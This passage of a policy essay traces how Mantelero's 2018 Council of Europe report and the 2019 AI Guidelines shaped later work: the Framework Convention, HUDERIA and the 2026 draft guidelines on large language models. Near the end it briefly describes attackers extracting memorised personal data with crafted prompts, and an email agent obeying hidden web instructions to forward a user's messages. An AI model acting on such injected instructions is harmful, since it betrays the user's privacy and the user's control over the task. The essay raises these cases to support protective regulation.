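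Paragraph II.4 recommends that developers examine the quality, nature, origin and amount of their data, remove what they do not need and monitor the model's accuracy. The final text omits the advice to start small, which was in both earlier drafts. It suggests synthetic data as one possible solution. A footnote added after a Swiss request explains that synthetic data are artificial records generated from a model of real data. For example, a bank might train a fraud detector on invented transactions that follow the same patterns as its customers' payments. Synthetic data need to resemble the real data to be useful, so they may also reproduce bias in the real data.

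### Monitoring systems in use

Because some problems with algorithms appear only after release, Mantelero proposes "algorithm vigilance", modelled on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they reach the market. A drug trial may include too few patients to reveal a rare side effect, so doctors and manufacturers report suspected reactions, and regulators can change the warnings or withdraw the drug. He wants a similarly quick response when an algorithm produces unexpected and dangerous results. His example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks in less than a day.

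The comparison with drug monitoring is useful but incomplete. Unlike a drug, whose composition normally stays the same after approval, software can change with an update or, like Tay, through contact with its users. Monitoring therefore has to detect changes in the product as well as rare effects. Drug monitoring also depends on a central place to send reports and a regulator with power to act, neither of which Mantelero discusses. A footnote quotes *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, published by The Public Voice, on an institution's duty to terminate a system that people can no longer control, but the Committee's Guidelines contain no such duty.

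The October draft assigned algorithm vigilance to supervisory authorities and controllers. Latvia's Data State Inspectorate, a supervisory authority, asked what adopting "forms of algorithm vigilance" would require of it. It was unsure whether the phrase implied new obligations outside its existing functions that might require particular means or procedures. The November draft left the basic task with controllers and encouraged authorities to develop vigilance programmes for AI that could significantly affect people's rights.

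In the adopted text, paragraph II.10 gives the task to developers, manufacturers and service providers. Paragraph III.3 recommends that supervisory authorities have sufficient resources to support and monitor these companies' programmes. This largely resolves Latvia's concern and makes the companies best able to correct a faulty system responsible for the work. But controllers are no longer named, although they may be the first to see a problem. For example, a police force could notice long before its supplier that the software keeps sending cars to the same streets. II.10 mentions the accountability of "all relevant stakeholders", which could include the force, but does not recommend that it report such problems.

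### Public procurement and liability

Public bodies can demand better information when they buy AI. Mantelero thinks they need stricter safeguards than other users because they have power over citizens and provide essential services. They should first ask whether they need AI for the task. If they do, the purchasing rules may require suppliers to be transparent and to assess the system beforehand, and the contract can make exceptions to trade secrecy so that auditors can examine the system. A well-written contract could address the problems found by Brauneis and Goodman, whom Mantelero quotes. They found that governments kept inadequate records of their algorithms and did not insist enough on disclosure, while contractors claimed trade secrecy.

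The October draft said that procurement procedures "could" impose duties of transparency and prior assessment. Germany asked for adequate protection of business secrets. Switzerland asked for transparency of algorithms and for periodic checks after the initial assessment. The November draft turned the option into a recommendation and added a duty of vigilance, but made all the duties subject to "secrecy safeguarded by law". The adopted paragraph III.2 replaced "secrecy" with "confidentiality".

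This condition complicates Mantelero's proposal for exceptions to trade secrecy but does not necessarily rule it out. The law usually allows the owner of a trade secret to disclose it voluntarily, so a police force could refuse to buy software unless the supplier agreed to an independent audit. The force would have much less bargaining power after signing the contract.

If prevention fails, the law has to determine who pays for the harm. Mantelero favours extending product liability to algorithms and "channelling all liability to the producer". This could spare an injured person from working out which of several organisations was at fault. He considers it more workable than a proposal from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, for each company or public body to have a team responsible for its algorithms. But a legislator could adopt both, since a team can prevent harm and liability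 rules decide who pays afterwards.

Placing all liability on the producer could also make buyers careless. A police force might use a model in a city it was never suitable for and leave the producer to pay for the consequences. The sergeant would have another reason to follow the map if the producer were liable for its errors but she could still be disciplined for ignoring it. Mantelero leaves the choice of liability rules to national legislators, and the Guidelines do not address who should compensate people harmed by AI.

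## Use in later Council of Europe work on AI

Mantelero himself made the clearest later use of the report and the Guidelines. In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Mantelero wrote *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, dated 15 June 2020, to help CAHAI do this. The paper cites the Guidelines throughout and names a 2019 work by Mantelero as one of their preliminary studies. It shows that his ideas reached CAHAI, but because he wrote it, it is weak evidence that anyone else had taken them up.

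### Deriving AI principles from existing treaties

Mantelero began with treaties that states had already accepted, though the drafters did not have AI in mind. He chose four fields: data protection, health, democracy and justice. He first identified the principles that govern each field, then restated them to fit AI, and finally compared the fields to see which principles they share. To restate the principles, he relied on non-binding texts such as the Guidelines, which apply a treaty's principles in more detail.

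Transparency is an example of why Mantelero thought the second stage necessary. In data protection and medicine, information mainly helps a person decide whether to accept a use of data or a treatment. If citizens draft a bill together on an online platform, they also need to know how its software selects contributions, because the selection affects a decision that binds everyone. Mantelero concludes that transparency has a collective side in a democracy, which a charter that only lists "transparency" would leave out.

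In a February 2020 survey, departments of the Council of Europe were asked which principles should guide AI. They mentioned non-discrimination 15 times, diversity and inclusion 13 times, and privacy and data protection 11 times. Participation, one of the five key elements in Mantelero's 2018 report, came up five times, and accountability three times. Mantelero warns that the questions were open-ended and the categories overlapped, so the counts are only a rough guide to priorities.

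The data protection part of the paper sets out 17 principles and cites the Guidelines in footnotes to 14 of them. For four of these (human control, precaution, freedom of choice and the right to object), it cites no other instrument. This is awkward in a study of binding law. Convention 108+, for example, has no express precautionary principle. Mantelero proposed precaution in his report, the Committee put it into the non-binding Guidelines, and he then presented it to CAHAI as a principle drawn from the existing legal framework. His method allows this because it includes non-binding texts that implement a treaty, but a state that had accepted only the treaty could reasonably object.

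He also strengthened some of the wording that delegations had weakened. He changed "should be encouraged" in the Guidelines' provision on participatory risk assessment to "shall be developed", although states may make exceptions in the public interest. The paper gives meaningful control to "human beings" rather than only to data subjects. But he left the paragraph on expert committees as an encouragement, and the duty to tell people about an AI system still applies only when they interact with it directly.

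Mantelero went beyond the 2018 report by extending several principles to data that do not identify anyone. He argues that requirements such as data quality should also apply to these data, because decisions based on them affect individuals and groups. For example, a city might use aggregated travel data to decide which bus routes to cut. This need not involve personal data, but poor data could leave a neighbourhood without a bus.

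### What health law added

In health law, Mantelero drew mainly on the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. He began with its principle of the primacy of the human being, which he interpreted to mean that better performance by an AI system should not override people's interests and welfare. He also adapted its principle of equitable access to health care to cover the benefits of AI. This was a useful addition to work concerned mostly with harm, since people can also lose out when they lack access to a useful system.

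Mantelero also found in medicine a partial answer to his earlier doubts about consent. He now suggests that when a treatment relies on AI too complex or opaque for a patient to assess, consent cannot be its only basis, and doctors should also have to meet the principle of beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good. This works better in medicine than elsewhere because doctors have a professional duty to their patients, while an advertising company, for example, has no comparable duty to the people it profiles.

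Mantelero also borrowed a model from medical device regulation. Under the EU rules he cites, a manufacturer can assess a low-risk device itself, while the riskiest devices need authorisation before sale. He thinks AI law could use similar tiers based on effects on human rights, but admits that AI products are harder to classify because they are so varied. The same language model, for example, might summarise both novels and medical records.

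Ethics has a smaller role in the paper than in the report. In 2018 Mantelero wanted assessors to consider each community's social and ethical values because those values differ. In 2020 he cited the same differences as a reason not to base international regulation on ethics, and wrote that only human rights can provide a "universal reference". The two positions are compatible, since a treaty needs standards that many countries share, while a company assessing one product can consider local values. He left out ethical instruments partly because CAHAI had commissioned separate work on them.

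### CAHAI's feasibility study

The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (17 December 2020) cites the Guidelines when it discusses how to define AI. It groups their definition with those of two other Council of Europe bodies. All three definitions describe AI generically as a set of sciences, theories and techniques. The citation concerns terminology rather than any of Mantelero's proposals. His June paper has a more important connection to the study, because it is identified on its cover as part of the study's preparation.

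Some of the reasoning in CAHAI's study resembles Mantelero's. CAHAI also holds that the effects of AI depend on the setting in which people use it, and calls for a legal response that fills gaps in existing law. It warns that a system applied to millions of people can harm thousands even if its error rate is close to zero. Mantelero made a related point in 2018, when he contrasted a machine's repeated flaw with an individual human error. CAHAI's version is more careful because it adds that the same reach can help reduce human error and bias. The footnotes to this passage cite other scholars, so the similarity alone does not show that CAHAI took the point from him.

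### The Framework Convention

CAHAI's successor negotiated the Framework Convention, a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when states and companies use AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. Since January 2026 a new steering committee on digital technologies, CDNET, has been its custodian, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

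The treaty shares ideas with Mantelero's report but does not mention it or the Guidelines, although its preamble refers to Convention 108. His 2020 paper is one known contribution to the early preparations for the treaty.

The treaty covers privacy, the report's starting point, in one short article. Article 11 requires parties to protect privacy and personal data through the domestic and international rules that apply to them. It adds little for states that already accept Convention 108+, but it can also cover states that do not.

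Article 16 is closer to the core of the report. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to repeat this work throughout a system's life. Including democracy extends the assessment beyond individual rights, as Mantelero wanted, but the assessment does not treat community values as a separate category. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. This gives a treaty basis to his 2018 suggestion that legislators aim to curb some applications, though each state decides which uses are unacceptable.

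Article 16 requires parties to consider the views of people whose rights may be affected, but only "where appropriate". Article 19 calls for public discussion and consultation on important questions about AI. It closely resembles Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, which Mantelero had proposed in 2020 to extend to AI. The resemblance suggests his influence but does not prove it, because the negotiators could have drawn on the Oviedo Convention directly. Neither article gives a community the power to refuse a system, which was the most ambitious part of his "zero option".

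The Framework Convention deals with human involvement in automated decisions better than the Guidelines do. A police force could avoid the Guidelines' rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a sergeant approve every patrol plan. Her approval would not take the plan outside Article 14 of the Convention, which covers decisions that AI made or "substantially informed" and requires parties to ensure that affected people have enough information to contest them. But Article 8, on transparency and oversight, contains nothing as specific as Mantelero's demand that the sergeant be free to reject the software's result.

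The treaty will bind only the parties that ratify it. Each party must apply the treaty's rules to public bodies and to companies acting for them, but may choose different measures for other companies if those measures serve the treaty's purpose. The Guidelines, which are not binding, make no such distinction.

### HUDERIA and *Beyond Data*

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is meant to give assessors the practical guidance that a treaty requiring risk assessment does not provide. Its four main parts are an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to mitigate them.

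Suppose a city wants software to rank families waiting for public housing. The assessors would first look at what the software does, which data it uses and how officials will rely on it, then decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. They would identify the people affected, including families who might struggle to attend a meeting or complete an online form, and plan how to involve them. Next they would judge how serious and how likely each possible harm is, how many people it would affect and whether the city could reverse it. A family the software wrongly ranks near the bottom might spend years in unsafe housing, which a later correction could not undo. Finally, they would choose measures to prevent or reduce the harm, and repeat the assessment as the system changed.

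HUDERIA gives more guidance than Mantelero's report on how to involve people. It also makes assessments easier to compare between countries by using human rights, democracy and the rule of law as its standards. The drawback is that it has no separate layer for local ethical and social values. In the housing example, residents might disagree about whether long-standing local families deserve priority. Human rights law could rule out some answers, such as ethnic preference, but allow several others.

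HUDERIA's resemblance to the report does not prove that the report influenced it, because Mantelero had borrowed from earlier work on human rights impact assessment that was also available to HUDERIA's designers.

Mantelero developed his own method, the human rights, ethical and social impact assessment (HRESIA), in his 2022 book *Beyond Data*. The method continues the broad assessment in the 2018 report. He had already used the acronym in a 2018 journal article, so he was developing the method at about the same time as the report.

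The book defines the human rights part much more precisely. An assessor estimates the likelihood of harm from its probability and the number of people exposed, and its severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it. Mantelero tries the approach on an internet-connected talking doll and on a planned smart district in Toronto. He assesses each right separately. A single total could let a gain in one right hide a serious loss in another, a problem similar to the one he raised in 2018 when he objected to judging machines by total errors. The scores still depend on judgement, and two assessors could disagree about how grave it is for a company to record a child's conversation with a doll.

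HRESIA retains ethical and social values as a complement to human rights. Experts and the people affected help to identify these values in each case. Mantelero therefore still considered ethics after the CAHAI paper, but he separated the questions that human rights law can answer from those that need local discussion. This distinction was already implicit in the three layers of values, though much less developed.

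### The Committee's work on large language models

The Committee of Convention 108 returned to AI with work on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language. At its plenary in June 2025, it endorsed Barberá and Popa-Fabre's expert report *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), as the Council of Europe's *Committee of Convention 108* (2025) records. The two experts interviewed developers, companies and public bodies that use LLMs, auditors, regulators and researchers, and found that organisations managed privacy risks inconsistently and often informally.

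They explain one new risk with the case of a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials. A chatbot falsely presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. LLMs learn associations from words that appear in similar contexts, and his name had often appeared near descriptions of those crimes. The error could have occurred even if every article in the training data was accurate, so checking data quality, as the 2019 Guidelines recommend, would not have been enough to prevent it.

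The Committee has since been turning this work into guidelines. The fullest available version is the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* of 12 May 2026. Under this draft, the principle of accuracy applies to a model's output as well as to the data that went into it, and a false statement about an identifiable person can itself be personal data. The journalist could rely on this, but correcting one answer does not guarantee that the model will not repeat the falsehood in another.

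A model can also memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them, including names, email addresses and telephone numbers. Attackers can extract such details with carefully chosen prompts. Memorisation is more likely when the same passage appears many times in the data, so the 2019 advice to remove redundant data is useful here for a reason Mantelero did not discuss. But deleting a person's record from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The draft acknowledges that this complicates requests for correction and erasure, particularly when several companies have built or adapted the system.

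The draft is more cautious than the Guidelines about synthetic data. It warns that artificial records can preserve patterns from real people and, combined with other information, help identify them.

AI agents create a different difficulty because they can search, open files and use other services in pursuit of a goal. For example, an assistant with access to a woman's email might be booking her a hotel when it visits a website with hidden instructions to forward her messages to a stranger. The assistant might obey this prompt injection attack before she sees anything. Mantelero's "effective freedom" to reject a result depends on someone receiving a recommendation and having time to consider it. Before an agent starts, people may need to limit what it can open or send. The draft calls for access controls, monitoring and human oversight, and notes that it may be hard to determine which of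 the companies involved is the controller.

The draft's treatment of prediction is less convincing. It warns of "predictive data-caging", in which systems anticipate people's behaviour and steer their later choices. Its evidence includes a study reporting a 43.09% improvement in predicting sports goods purchases at Walmart, but better prediction does not by itself show that shoppers have less freedom. Still, the concern about hidden influence continues Mantelero's concern about nudging, and the ability to infer sensitive facts from ordinary data makes it more serious.

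To manage all these risks, the draft sets out four steps: identify, assess, mitigate and monitor. The monitoring step resembles algorithm vigilance. The draft distinguishes risks in the model itself, such as memorisation, from risks in the system built around it, such as a memory function that keeps users' conversations. It also uses HUDERIA's context analysis, stakeholder engagement and mitigation plan, and bases its approach on Article 10 of Convention 108+ and Article 16 of the Framework Convention.

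One passage states that an assessment does not make processing legitimate simply by being carried out, and that an organisation should not begin processing, or should stop it, if safeguards are insufficient. This is firmer than anything comparable in the 2019 Guidelines. The description of the method in the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* of 25 February 2026 does not include this warning. Mantelero had also wanted public bodies to ask whether they needed AI at all.

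The May draft does not name the 2019 Guidelines or Mantelero's report. It says only that it builds on the Committee's "previous work". The footnote number after that phrase leads to a note on why LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so the drafters may have meant to list the earlier texts and left the reference out. The draft still shows continuity within the same Committee and contains several similar ideas.

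The draft was also unfinished. Its table of contents lists specific guidance for developers, users and regulators, and advice on implementation, but the text stops before these sections. In June 2026 the plenary asked delegations for comments and planned to discuss the draft further at its next meetings, according to the Council of Europe minutes. By contrast, it set the November plenary as the date for adopting separate guidelines on neuroscience. In September PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* reported that the LLM guidelines would go to the Bureau that month, on the way to adoption in November. The Committee does not appear to have published an adopted version by early December 2026.
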